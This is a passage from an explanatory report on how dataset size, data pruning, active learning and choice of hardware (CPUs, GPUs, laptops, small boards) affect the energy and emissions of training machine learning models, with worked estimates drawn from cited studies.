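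In another experiment, the researchers trained 93 models of different sizes for different numbers of epochs on a fixed dataset of 100 million tokens. They note that this is about as much text as a large web collection yields for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering. For a single epoch, the model that uses computation most efficiently has about 7 million parameters and takes about 12 watt-hours to train at the assumed rate. The lowest error was less than half that model's, but reaching it took around 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs.

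Muennighoff and colleagues put the increase in computation at around 7,000 times, although multiplying their ranges gives at most 3,600. Even at 3,600 times the computation, energy use would rise from 12 watt-hours to 42 kWh. The OpenGlobalRights essay recommends small datasets for languages with little digital text, and a developer who wanted the best possible model for one of those languages would have a reason to use that much energy.

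The experiment also partly supports the small-data argument, because beyond a certain point, more parameters and epochs made the models worse. Nobody therefore has a good reason to use millions of kWh training on 100 million tokens. The size of a dataset limits how much computation is worth doing, but that limit is thousands of times higher than the minimum.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how good a language model can become when trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) describes ELC-BERT, which won both tracks in the first year, and presents the contest partly as a response to the environmental harm and expense of massive training runs.

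Some winning entries in the BabyLM Challenge had long training runs for such small datasets. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), ELC-BERT went through its 100-million-word dataset more than 450 times and its 10-million-word dataset more than 2,000 times. It trained on about as many samples as BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with a training set about 3% as large. Another winning entry, in a track with looser rules, recombined pieces of text from 100 million words into as many training samples as a 4-billion-word dataset would provide.

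The version of ELC-BERT trained on 100 million words scored 85% on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, against 75% for the best of the organisers' baseline models. It is unclear how much repetition contributed, because the organisers give much of the credit to the model's design. Repetition may also help BERT-type models more than the models Muennighoff and colleagues tested, because BERT-type models learn by filling in hidden words, and developers can hide different words on each pass.

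Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that entries using more computation again tended to score higher in 2024. *GPT or BERT* (2024), which introduced one of that year's winners, acknowledges that the model's lead over the baselines may come mostly from the baselines' smaller training budget.

Since 2025, the organisers have limited the number of words a model may process, counting repeats, to 1 billion in the main track and 100 million in the smaller track. For most entrants, this allows about ten passes through the training data. The organisers wanted to make training more like a child's experience and give groups with less computing power a fairer chance. They did not mention emissions as a reason.

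*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the link between computation and score was much weaker with the limit in place, and not strong in either of these tracks. This may be partly because the limit led entries to use more similar amounts of computation.

The 2025 baselines give a realistic example of how much computation a smaller dataset saves. The organisers trained GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner's design, for ten epochs on each dataset, using 120 million parameters for the larger dataset and 31 million for the smaller. The published training settings imply that the larger model processed about 1.6 billion tokens and the smaller one 160 million. By the rule of six, training took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 3.2 and 0.08 kWh at the assumed rate. Training on a tenth of the data therefore took about a thirty-ninth of the computation.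 The reduction would have been tenfold with a fixed model size and a hundredfold under the 20-token rule. For one version of the model, the average score on language tasks fell from 62.7 with the larger dataset to 57.3 with the smaller.

Entrants can still use more computation by training a larger model. Gul and colleagues decided against limiting FLOPs directly, partly because they are harder for entrants to count than words. Because BabyLM has no such limit, it is a useful benchmark for *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). A recursive Transformer sends each token through the same layers several times, so training it takes more than six operations per parameter for each token. Long training also continues in other contests. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a report on a contest for Chinese-language models, describes a system whose final run lasted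 30 epochs.

### Scarce data and plentiful computing

Large developers may soon face the same shortage of data, but with far more computing power. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train language models grows fourfold each year, while text on the web grows by only 3%. They therefore looked for the best way to train on a fixed dataset when computation is unlimited.

They used 200 million tokens, for which the 20-token rule recommends a model with 10 million parameters. With standard methods, adding epochs or parameters eventually led to overfitting. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Models now kept improving up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. They trained the largest model for eight epochs, which takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the rule of six, or 37 kWh at the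 assumed rate. Training the 10-million-parameter model for one epoch would take about 0.033 kWh.

Training several models separately and combining their predictions worked even better. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower error than Kim and colleagues predict for a single model of unlimited size. They estimate that by combining all these techniques, developers could get as much from 200 million tokens as standard methods get from 5.17 times as much text. This figure assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, so no actual training run could fully reach it.

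Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight models combined, and it kept 83% of the improvement. The single model takes less computation to run than the eight combined, but developers still have to train the eight first. Researchers call such methods data-efficient, but they are not necessarily energy-efficient. In these experiments, the models learned more from the same data because the researchers used more computation.

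### A test on simpler methods

Many small projects do not need a neural network. In *Data-Centric Green AI: An Exploratory Empirical Study*, Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested whether changing only the dataset could save energy with older machine-learning methods. They trained spam filters on 5,574 text messages, using six algorithms and a computer with a four-core processor. In one set of tests they removed whole messages, and in another they removed some of the 8,169 features, the numbers that describe each message. Nearly all the features were based on how often particular words appear. In both sets they reduced the data in steps of 10% and repeated each test 30 times.

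Removing rows cut the energy use of random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, by up to 92%. That saving probably came from using a tenth of the messages, in which case energy use fell roughly in proportion to the data. The filter also became somewhat less accurate, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.05 as long as at least a fifth of the messages remained.

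Removing features cut energy use by up to about 75%, often with almost no loss of accuracy. Random forest used 74.8% less energy, while its F1 score fell by only 0.06%. Verdecchia and colleagues kept the most informative features at each step, so most of the features they removed probably contributed little to the result.

These large percentage savings represent tiny amounts of energy. Random forest, the most energy-intensive algorithm, used about 2 joules per run on the full dataset, as much as a 50-watt laptop draws in 0.04 seconds. Software estimates for such short runs may not be very accurate, although repeating the tests reduces random error. The savings also exclude the energy used to reduce the dataset, which added about 5% on average when the researchers prepared the data and trained the model once. Since they tested only one dataset, the savings could be quite different for other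 tasks.

The choice of algorithm affected energy use more than the amount of data did. On the full dataset, random forest used almost 200 times as much energy as nearest neighbours. When Verdecchia and colleagues removed features, nearest neighbours, unlike the other algorithms, saved almost no energy. Its energy use fell by at most 0.9%, while its F1 score fell by up to 98%. Removing rows cut its energy use by up to 62%.

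Using fewer features saved little training energy because the nearest neighbours algorithm does little more during training than store the examples, whereas most algorithms work out rules or adjust numbers. To classify a new message, it finds the most similar stored messages and assigns the label that most of them have. This comparison is the main work, but it happens during inference, so a measurement of training energy leaves it out. With most of the words missing, many messages probably looked alike, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

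## Whether a smaller dataset can produce an equally good model

Verdecchia and colleagues discarded most of the text messages in their dataset without making their spam filter much worse, so many of the messages probably added little to its training. Large collections of photographs and web text also contain redundant examples. Finding and removing them, called data pruning, is a common way to make a coreset. But pruning requires a large dataset to start with, which many artists and speakers of smaller languages have never had.

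### How data pruning works

A program scores every example by how much the model is likely to learn from it and discards the lowest-scoring ones. The developer then trains the model on the rest. In *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) score images by how much a model's predictions for them fluctuate during training. They first train a model on the whole dataset and record, in every epoch, the probability it gives to each image's correct label. For every run of ten consecutive epochs, they calculate the standard deviation of each image's probabilities, which measures how widely they vary. The image's score is the average of these standard deviations.

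A clear photograph of a dog might get a probability that alternates between 0.95 and 0.97, which gives a score of about 0.01. A photograph with the wrong label might stay near 0.05 and also score close to zero. An image whose probability alternates between 0.3 and 0.8 scores about 0.26 and stays in the dataset. The rule therefore removes both images that the model learns easily and images that it can't learn, many of which appear to have wrong labels.

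He and colleagues tested this rule on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The table shows the percentage of test images that Swin-T, an image classifier, labelled correctly.

| Images kept | Highest-scoring images | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.58 | 79.58 |
| 75% | 79.54 | 77.82 |
| 60% | 78.49 | 75.93 |
| 50% | 77.64 | 74.54 |

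Removing a quarter of the images had no detectable effect on accuracy, given that repeated runs differ by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Removing half lowered accuracy by about two points. The chosen images also worked fairly well for other models. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an older design, fell by 0.4 points when it was trained on the three-quarters selected using Swin-T.

When images are scored one at a time, two nearly identical pictures can both score highly, even though the second adds little. The method in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts a penalty for similarity between the selected examples. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method can remove up to 35% of ImageNet-1K without loss, although a caption in the same paper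 gives 25 to 30%.

### Measured energy savings

Wilson and colleagues argue that researchers often promote pruning as a way to save energy but seldom check whether it does. Of ten papers on coresets that they sampled, three gave energy efficiency as a motive and only one measured energy savings. For their own measurements, they removed 25% of ImageNet-1K and trained three classifiers on one A100 GPU. They trained each one three times, for ten epochs each time, and recorded the energy used by the processor and GPU with CarbonTracker.

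| Model | kWh per epoch, all images | kWh per epoch, 75% of images | Energy saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.280 | 0.199 | 29% | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.394 | 0.265 | 33% | 40% |
| Swin-T | 0.700 | 0.530 | 24% | 24% |

Computation is proportional to the number of images processed, so it should have fallen by 25% for all three models. ResNet-50's energy use fell by more than that, probably because the GPU spent less time waiting for data. Its average power (energy divided by time) rose from about 581 to 653 watts on the smaller dataset, which is consistent with a busier GPU. For Swin-T, which needs more time per image, power stayed at about 715 watts and the energy saving was close to 25%.

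The smaller dataset may have fitted better into the computer's memory. If so, faster storage could bring much of the extra saving without removing any images. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, also warn that caching and data loading distort short timing tests, especially on datasets the size of ImageNet. A figure of 25% is therefore a safer estimate of what pruning itself saves.

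Wilson and colleagues removed images at random and took their accuracy figures from the papers on pruning methods, so they did not show both the energy saving and the preserved accuracy in the same experiment. This hardly affects the energy result, because a carefully chosen image takes about as much computation as a random one, but it matters more for accuracy. Training Swin-T on a random 75% of the images would have lowered its accuracy by nearly two points, and ResNet-50, which had the largest energy saving, lost 0.4 points in He and colleagues' test.

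They also estimated the total energy that pruning could reduce. By their count, researchers trained models from scratch on ImageNet-1K about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025. If each run used 118 kWh, the figure for a 300-epoch run of ResNet-50, the total would be 5.46 GWh and about 2,429 tonnes of CO2e.

The count of training runs is uncertain and, judging by the paper's own tables, appears to contain two errors. Wilson and colleagues multiplied the number of publications that mention ImageNet by the share of all papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that trained a model on it. They needed the share among only the ICLR papers that mention ImageNet. They also seem to have matched the yearly shares to the publications in reverse order. Correcting both errors with their own figures gives about 115,000 runs, 13.6 GWh and 6,000 tonnes.

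Other assumptions may make the total too high. Liu and Han's standard ImageNet run lasts 90 epochs, not 300, and researchers outside machine-learning conferences may be more likely to use a model someone else has trained. But even 6,000 tonnes over nine years is less than the 8,930 tonnes Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B alone.

### When choosing the data pays off

The measured savings leave out the energy used to choose the coreset. He and colleagues' method needs a complete training run on the full dataset before it can discard a single image. The number of later runs needed to recover that energy is:

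runs to break even = energy used to choose the data ÷ energy saved per run

For ResNet-50, a 300-epoch run takes 118 kWh on all the images and 79 kWh on the pruned set, so each run on the pruned set saves 39 kWh. If scoring the images takes 118 kWh, scoring and three pruned runs use 356 kWh in total, compared with 355 kWh for three runs on the full dataset. After four runs the totals are 436 and 473 kWh, so pruning saves energy overall from the fourth run. If pruning saves only 25% per run, it saves energy overall from the fifth.

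This calculation ignores the model that the scoring run produces, which has already trained on all the data. If the developer can use that model, pruning saves energy only from the second model onward. Training two models then takes 198 kWh with pruning and 236 kWh without it.

Pruning makes the most sense for public datasets. Wilson and colleagues calculate that if the creators of ImageNet-1K had published it with 25% fewer images, researchers would have saved 1.4 to 1.9 GWh by 2025, even using the original count of 46,000 runs. One scoring run would have used a trivial amount of energy by comparison.

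Scoring examples with less computation would also help. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) gives an example of another pruning method in which training the scoring model takes about 69% of all the computation, more than twice as much as training on the selected examples. *SubZeroCore* (2025) avoids this step by choosing examples for how well they cover the dataset. Tan and colleagues can use an existing open model to compare images, and their selection step processes 12 million examples in 37 minutes.

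A developer can also save energy by training on every image for fewer epochs, which requires no scoring. Liu and Han compared this option with pruning, counting the time spent on both choosing the data and training. They tested 11 ways of selecting images, including random choice, and repeated most experiments three times. For each of two smaller image datasets, they set eight time budgets and looked for the most accurate model within each budget. In all sixteen comparisons, the most accurate model was trained on either a random sample or the full dataset.

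In their ImageNet experiments, training a small classifier on the full dataset for 44 epochs took about 17 hours on one GPU and gave 66.17% accuracy. The same time was enough to select half the images by herding, which picks images that together resemble the average of their category, and train on them for 59 epochs. This gave only 64.12% accuracy, and selecting the images took 5.45 of the 17 hours. The usual 90 epochs on the full dataset gives 67.82%, so roughly halving the training time lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

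Selecting a smaller coreset isn't much faster, because the program still has to examine the whole dataset. Liu and Han found that at least 95% of the selection time for herding didn't depend on how many images they kept. When they kept only 5% of ImageNet, selection took 62 to 77% of the total time for the more elaborate methods.

Liu and Han measured time, not energy, though time is a reasonable guide to energy use when everything runs on the same GPU. They did not test the methods of He and colleagues or Tan and colleagues, which might have chosen better images. But a method that first needs a full training run still couldn't outperform the others under a budget too small for that run.

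### Selecting text for language models

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) studies how to choose examples from a large, general collection when fine-tuning a language model for one task. Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted the computation used to select the data as well as to train the models.

The table compares the energy needed to score their collection of about 100 million tokens with the energy needed for one epoch of training. The energy column assumes 10¹¹ operations per joule, as before, and the training figure comes from the rule of six.

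| Task | Computation (FLOP) | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Score by words shared with the target task | 10⁸ | almost none |
| Score by similarity of meaning, using a small model | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.1 kWh |
| Score by how well a 7-billion-parameter model predicts the text | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4 kWh |
| Score by each example's effect on training that model | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 23 kWh |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 12 kWh |

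Scoring by prediction needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the computation of training. If the scoring model is as large as the model being trained, a one-epoch run saves energy only if the developer discards more than a third of the text. Measuring each example's effect on training takes about as much computation as two epochs, so it can't save energy in a one-epoch run.

The experimental results matched this arithmetic. The most compute-intensive method usually chose the best examples, but for models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the two least intensive methods gave better results for the same total computation. The more intensive methods became worthwhile at 70 billion parameters, when a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring. Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about five times as large as the scoring model for the prediction method to be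 worthwhile, and ten times as large for the method based on training effects. Reusing the scores also helps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the most intensive method matched the best alternatives when Yin and Rush divided its scoring computation among 10 tasks, and beat them at 20.

These results suggest that using a model to select training data makes more sense for large developers than for someone with a laptop. A person fine-tuning a small model doesn't have a much smaller model to score the data, and may never reuse the selected data. Selecting data by matching words takes almost no energy on any computer, so it is the obvious choice for a small project.

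Developers also filter web text before training a language model from scratch. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu dataset keeps only web pages that a classifier has rated as educational. At this scale, filtering can use much less energy than training. A classifier with 100 million parameters, performing two operations per parameter per token, would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to read a trillion tokens, or about 560 kWh at the assumed rate. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 117,000 kWh, so a filter that removed even 1% of the tokens would save more energy than it used.

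Filtering a dataset reduces training energy only if the developer then trains on fewer tokens. A developer who replaces the discarded text with other text may get a better model but uses no less energy in training. There are few published measurements of the energy use or emissions of filtering itself. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of BLOOM that attributes 3.3 tonnes of CO2e, or 5% of the total, to activities including data processing and benchmarking. They also cite the creators of a 3-trillion-token dataset, who reported which computers they used for filtering but not the energy use or emissions.

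### Active learning

Pruning usually starts with labelled examples, but many projects have plenty of text or images and no labels. In active learning, a developer labels a few examples, trains a model on them and uses it to find the unlabelled examples for which its predictions are least certain. People label those, the developer trains the model again, and the cycle repeats. Developers usually use active learning to save human labour, but some researchers have also proposed it as a way to reduce emissions.

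*Potentials and Limitations of Active Learning* tested active learning on 12 collections of text, using CodeCarbon to track electricity use while fine-tuning an existing language model. Each cycle added 50 examples, until the training set reached 3 to 10% of the available data. The resulting models were often nearly as accurate as models trained once on the full dataset, but producing them usually caused more emissions. The main reason was the search for examples the model was uncertain about, which required processing all the unlabelled text in every cycle. For one dataset, the search alone emitted 4.9 times as much as training on the full dataset.

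Adding more examples at each step and searching a smaller pool of text reduced this overhead. On a collection of political claims, adding 250 examples at a time and searching 70% of the pool brought emissions below those of full training and lowered the F1 score by only 0.02.

In the same study, random samples averaging 5.63% of the data gave an F1 score only 0.05 below the full dataset's, and active learning usually improved on them by no more than a few hundredths. Training once on such a sample should take about a twentieth of the energy of training on the full dataset, and random selection requires no search. However, the model had already learned a great deal from other text, which is probably why it needed so few examples.

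In *Data Filtering for a Sustainable Model Training*, Scala, Flesca and Pontieri (2024) used active learning to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits on an ordinary computer with an Intel Core i5 processor. The network reached 94% accuracy with 31,000 images but only 73% with 6,000. Using about a fifth of the images cut the calculated energy by only about a third, from 0.016 to 0.011 kWh, so most of the computer's time probably went on something other than training, such as scoring the remaining images.

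### What a smaller dataset can leave out

Scarce data gives worse results than data chosen from a large collection, especially when a model is trained from scratch. Liu and Han trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten categories. It reached 95% accuracy when trained on all the images, 73% on a random 5,000 and 62% on a random 2,500. Using a tenth of the images for the same number of epochs saves about 90% of the computation, but the model makes nearly six times as many errors.

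A poor selection rule can be worse than random selection. One method that Liu and Han tested keeps the images on which a model makes the largest errors early in training. With 2,500 images chosen this way, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 15% accuracy, compared with 56% for the worst of 30 random samples, because the difficult images were too unlike typical members of their categories. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports a related problem on ImageNet, where all eight scoring rules tested made the categories more unequal in size and reduced accuracy. The researchers partly balanced the categories to deal with this.

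A model can also fail on rare cases with little effect on its average accuracy. If one photograph in a thousand shows an unusual situation, a model that fails on all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, too little to distinguish from normal variation between runs. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets cover more of these cases and generally help models cope with unfamiliar conditions. Both matter for self-driving cars, where a rare event can cause a crash.

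They reply that a developer can design the selection to protect rare groups. They trained a digit recogniser on a dataset in which 99% of the images had a colour that matched the digit, so the model could learn to rely on colour. Selecting a more balanced subset improved its results on digits with unusual colours. This works only for groups the developer knows about and can identify, and coloured digits are a much simpler problem than road traffic.

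Removing a moderate share of the training data doesn't always make a model less robust. He et al. tested whether their classifier could recognise that an image belonged to none of its categories. Its score improved slightly, from 21.98% with the full dataset to 22.61% after they removed 30% of the images.

The evidence is weakest for the image, text and music generators that many artists use. Nearly all the pruning experiments on images tested classifiers, which only have to tell categories apart. A generator also has to reproduce fine detail and unusual styles, and Wilson and colleagues warn that a subset good enough to train a classifier may not be good enough to train a generator. This matters more for a general-purpose image generator, which needs examples of nearly everything people might ask for. An artist who wants variations on one body of work may prefer a model that has learned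 little else.

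## Whether ordinary computers use less energy than GPUs and data centres

For a given model, dataset and number of epochs, the computation is fixed, so the energy used depends on the machine. Ordinary hardware draws less power than a GPU server but takes longer. A 15-watt laptop and a 220-watt GPU use the same energy if the laptop takes about 15 times as long (220 ÷ 15). Researchers have found that ordinary hardware uses less energy in some cases and more in others, mainly because some jobs keep a GPU busy while others leave it partly idle.

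### Idle power, parallel work and caches

A computer draws power before it does anything useful, so its energy use has two parts:

energy = (idle power + extra power for the job) × time

A machine that finishes sooner draws idle power for less time, but a server's idle power is much higher than an ordinary computer's. Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded 374 watts from an idle server with two V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017. An hour of idling on that server uses as much energy as 25 hours of work on a 15-watt laptop.

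A GPU has thousands of small processing cores and is efficient only when most of them are in use. Developers therefore supply the data in batches, groups of examples that the model processes together before its parameters are adjusted. A large model with a large batch involves millions of calculations that can run at the same time, but a tiny model with a small batch involves so few that most of the cores are idle while the computer sets up one short task after another. A CPU has far fewer cores, so it wastes less capacity when few calculations can run in parallel.

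GPUs also wait for data. Prashanthi, Kesanapalli and Simmhan (2022), in *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices*, divide each training step into three stages: the computer reads a batch from storage, the CPU prepares it (by cropping or resizing images, for example), and the GPU trains the model on it. If the program runs these stages one after another, the GPU idles during the first two. A better program prepares the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, but if the model is very small, the GPU can still finish each batch before the next is ready. This happened with LeNet, a digit recogniser with 60,000 parameters, on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small low-power computers with a GPU. Raising the GPU's clock speed did not necessarily help if the CPU was running slowly.

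Energy use also depends on whether a network fits in the processor's caches, which are small stores of fast memory on the chip itself. Fetching a number from a cache takes less time and energy than fetching it from main memory, so a network that fits in a cache can use much less energy per example than one that is slightly too large for it.

### Small networks on servers with and without GPUs

Tripp and colleagues, most of them at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, made the largest set of energy measurements for small networks, called BUTTER-E. It covers 63,527 training runs on 13 datasets, which are mostly tables of numbers but include a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each run its own server in a supercomputer and recorded the whole server's power once a minute, which avoids the gaps in chip sensors.

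All the networks were fully connected, a simple type in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They ranged from 32 parameters to 33.5 million and had 2 to 20 layers. Some runs used servers with two 18-core Intel Xeon CPUs and no GPU, which count as ordinary hardware. The others used servers with the same CPUs and two V100 GPUs.

Power meter readings on both kinds of server rose linearly with the number of examples per epoch, which confirms that half the data takes half the energy if nothing else changes. The researchers could therefore compare the servers by energy per example, in millijoules (thousandths of a joule).

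| | CPU server | GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Idle power | 220 W | 374 W |
| Median energy per example | 6.16 mJ | 9.47 mJ |
| Middle half of results | 2.41–16.32 mJ | 7.70–13.75 mJ |

The median was about a third lower on the CPU servers, although the ranges overlap widely. Part of the difference came from memory, because the GPU servers had eight times as much as the CPU server in the table. A CPU server with the larger memory idled at 309 watts, so the two GPUs account for only about 65 of the 154 watts of extra idle power. Correcting for the extra memory would lower the GPU median by at most a quarter, to about 7.2 mJ, which is still above the CPU median.

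The absolute difference is small. Training on 60,000 handwritten digits for 100 epochs means processing six million examples, which takes a median of 37 kilojoules (kJ) on a CPU and 57 kJ on a GPU. The CPU saves about 20 kJ (5.5 watt-hours), or 2.4 g of CO2 at the world-average carbon intensity.

These medians leave out the energy needed to start and finish a run. In a formula that Tripp and colleagues fitted to their measurements, that fixed amount is about 10 kJ on a CPU server and 272 kJ on a GPU server. Most runs lasted thousands of epochs, so the larger figure may include some energy used during training. Even so, it suggests that a GPU server is a poor choice for a job that lasts only a few minutes.

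The GPUs did badly because the networks were too small to keep them busy. On the GPU servers, energy per example hardly rose until a network reached about a million parameters, so training a 10,000-parameter network took almost as much energy per example as training one a hundred times larger. In a million-parameter network, a batch of 256 examples needs about 1.5 billion operations. Nvidia rates a V100 at roughly 14 trillion operations per second, so one could in theory finish the batch in about a tenth of a millisecond. Dividing the median energy for the batch by the server's idle power shows that it took up to 6.5 milliseconds. At that median energy, the server performed roughly 6 × 10⁸ operations per joule, less than a hundredth of the 10¹¹ assumed in the earlier examples.

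The turning point at a million parameters is close to the capacity of the V100's largest cache, about 1.5 million parameters. Past the turning point, energy use rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On the CPUs, which have three levels of cache, energy use rose more gradually from the start.

The number of layers also mattered. CPU servers used less energy than GPU servers on shallow networks but more on deep ones. Median energy use on the CPUs rose from 3.02 mJ per example with two layers to 9.94 mJ with 20, and each added layer took about half as much extra energy on the GPUs. The CPUs were still more efficient for deep networks with very narrow layers, whose intermediate results fitted in the CPU's fastest cache.

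Tripp and colleagues then asked how much energy was needed to reach a given level of error, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The smallest network that could reach it often didn't use the least energy. Larger networks needed somewhat fewer passes through the data, and as long as they fitted in a cache, each example took little extra energy. The network that used the least energy in total was almost always one whose working data (its parameters and the corrections to them) just filled a cache or slightly overflowed it. Shrinking a network from a million parameters to 50,000 to save energy may therefore use more, because the smaller network needs more passes through the data.

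The FLOP count is a poor guide to energy for networks this small, but it may be a better one for larger networks. BUTTER-E used chips from 2017, and its batch of 256 was small for two GPUs to share. It also included no image-processing networks or Transformers, the types that most artists use. Newer GPUs can do far more work in parallel, so they would probably leave even more of their capacity unused on the same tiny networks and be more efficient on large ones.

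### Laptops, desktops and a Raspberry Pi

A more recent test used machines that an artist or student might own. Sierra-Herrera, González Niño and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmarking Methodology for Machine Learning Hardware*, trained five models on a gaming desktop, a gaming laptop, an Apple MacBook with an M4 Pro chip and a Raspberry Pi 5. They repeated each test five times, running the CPU and GPU separately where possible. The table shows results for a network that classifies small photographs, trained for one epoch, and for XGBoost, which combines decision trees and works well on tables of numbers.

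| Processor | Time, image network | Power | Energy, image network | Energy, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop GPU (RTX 5060 Ti) | 12 s | 249 W | 2.9 kJ | 3.0 kJ |
| Laptop GPU (GTX 1660 Ti) | 21 s | 120 W | 2.5 kJ | 4.0 kJ |
| MacBook GPU | 22 s | 73 W | 1.6 kJ | not supported |
| MacBook CPU | 80 s | 68 W | 5.5 kJ | 2.2 kJ |
| Desktop CPU (Ryzen 7 7800X3D) | 163 s | 124 W | 20.2 kJ | 10.5 kJ |
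| Laptop CPU (Ryzen 7 4800H) | 277 s | 85 W | 23.6 kJ | 22.2 kJ |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,506 s | 12 W | 18.8 kJ | 15.4 kJ |

(The paper lists 2.0 kJ for the laptop GPU's image run, but its time and power multiply to 2.5.)

For the image network, each computer used less energy with its GPU than with its CPU. The GPU used about a third as much on the MacBook, a seventh on the desktop and a ninth on the gaming laptop. The Raspberry Pi drew a twentieth of the desktop GPU's power, but it took 129 times as long and used more than six times as much energy. Marks and colleagues chose a Raspberry Pi for their tiny image generator. If they build it, they could probably save energy by training it on a laptop's GPU and using the Pi only to run it.

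For XGBoost, the MacBook's CPU used the least energy. But on both Windows computers, the GPU used much less energy than the CPU, so CPUs are not always the best choice for tree-based models.

The other three models process sequences such as text, and software affected their results as much as hardware did. One simple sequence model took 58 seconds on the MacBook's CPU, which used the least energy measured for that model. The MacBook's GPU took 38 minutes and used 35 times as much energy, apparently because Apple's GPU software was poorly suited to that kind of model. Another model, an LSTM, took 26 minutes on the eight-core desktop CPU but only 77 seconds on a free Google cloud machine with two virtual CPU cores. The cloud machine had a newer version of TensorFlow, the program that ran the training, which may explain much of the gap.

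Training the LSTM for one epoch took less energy on the MacBook than on the desktop GPU (2.2 kJ against 5.6 kJ), but the resulting model had a higher error (3.19 against 2.85 on the Nvidia GPUs), so the energy figures overstate the MacBook's advantage. The main comparison also used the same batch size on every processor, although each had a different best setting. The power figures seem to cover whole computers, since several exceed the chips' ratings, but the description of how the researchers measured power is not entirely clear.

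A cleaner comparison is between two processors on the same board. In *Accelerated Training on Low-Power Edge Devices*, Ahmed, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2025) report that a small board's GPU trains about ten times faster than its CPU at nearly the same average power, so it uses roughly a tenth of the energy. Their main tests used a Jetson Nano with 4 GB of memory. In one, they kept the board below 7 watts and fine-tuned an image classifier on about 18,000 pictures of digits. Reaching 92% accuracy took an average of 77 minutes, and therefore at most 9 watt-hours.

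Without the 7-watt limit, the same training took 70 minutes but used more energy, because a chip needs disproportionately more power at its highest speeds. Batch size and GPU speed affected energy use even more than the limit did. Using the largest batch that fitted in memory, a common practice, took up to twice as much energy as the combination Ahmed and colleagues chose.

Advice to avoid GPUs for the sake of the climate is therefore wrong for most neural networks. Laptops and small boards can train them efficiently, but mostly because they contain small, energy-efficient GPUs.

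### A language model on a laptop, a phone and a GPU

The most favourable evidence for laptops comes from Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge*. They propose training large models on the spare capacity of people's phones and laptops. To support the idea, they trained OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, for 100 steps on three machines. Each step used 16 texts of 512 tokens.

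| Machine | Power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro (M2 Pro) | 15 W | 480 s | 2 Wh |
| Phone (Snapdragon 888) | 10 W | 3,510 s | 9.75 Wh |
| Nvidia A5000 GPU | 220 W | 250 s | 15.28 Wh |

The laptop took about twice as long as the GPU but used less than a seventh of the energy. The phone took 14 times as long but still used about a third less energy than the GPU.

The difference would matter for a real project. Ten passes through 100 million tokens would take about 1,220 times as much work as this test. At the same rates, the laptop would use 2.4 kWh over just under a week, and the GPU would use 18.7 kWh over three and a half days. At the world-average carbon intensity, the laptop's electricity would produce about 1.1 kg of CO2 and the GPU's about 8.3 kg.

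But the GPU was running far below its capacity. The 100 steps processed 819,200 tokens, which takes about 6.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the A5000 achieved about 2.5 trillion FLOP/s. That is 9% of Nvidia's rating of about 28 trillion FLOP/s for standard 32-bit arithmetic, and about 2% of its rating for the lower-precision arithmetic common in training, which is around four times higher.

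At 220 watts, the GPU would have had to finish in 33 seconds to match the laptop's 2 Wh. That requires about 19 trillion FLOP/s, which would be hard to reach in 32-bit arithmetic (68% of the rated speed) but much easier at lower precision (17%). Better settings might therefore have removed most of the laptop's advantage or reversed it, although they might also have made the laptop faster. Xue and colleagues do not explain the GPU's low speed. Loading the model and starting the program could account for part of it, since the test lasted only four minutes.

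The laptop's 15 watts also looks low. The MacBook that Sierra-Herrera and colleagues tested, with a chip two generations newer, drew between 29 and 88 watts during training. Xue and colleagues do not say how they obtained their power figures, and 15 watts may cover only the chip, or part of it. If the whole laptop drew 60 watts, the job would have used 8 Wh, which is still only about half the GPU's figure. The GPU's 220 watts may also exclude the rest of its computer.

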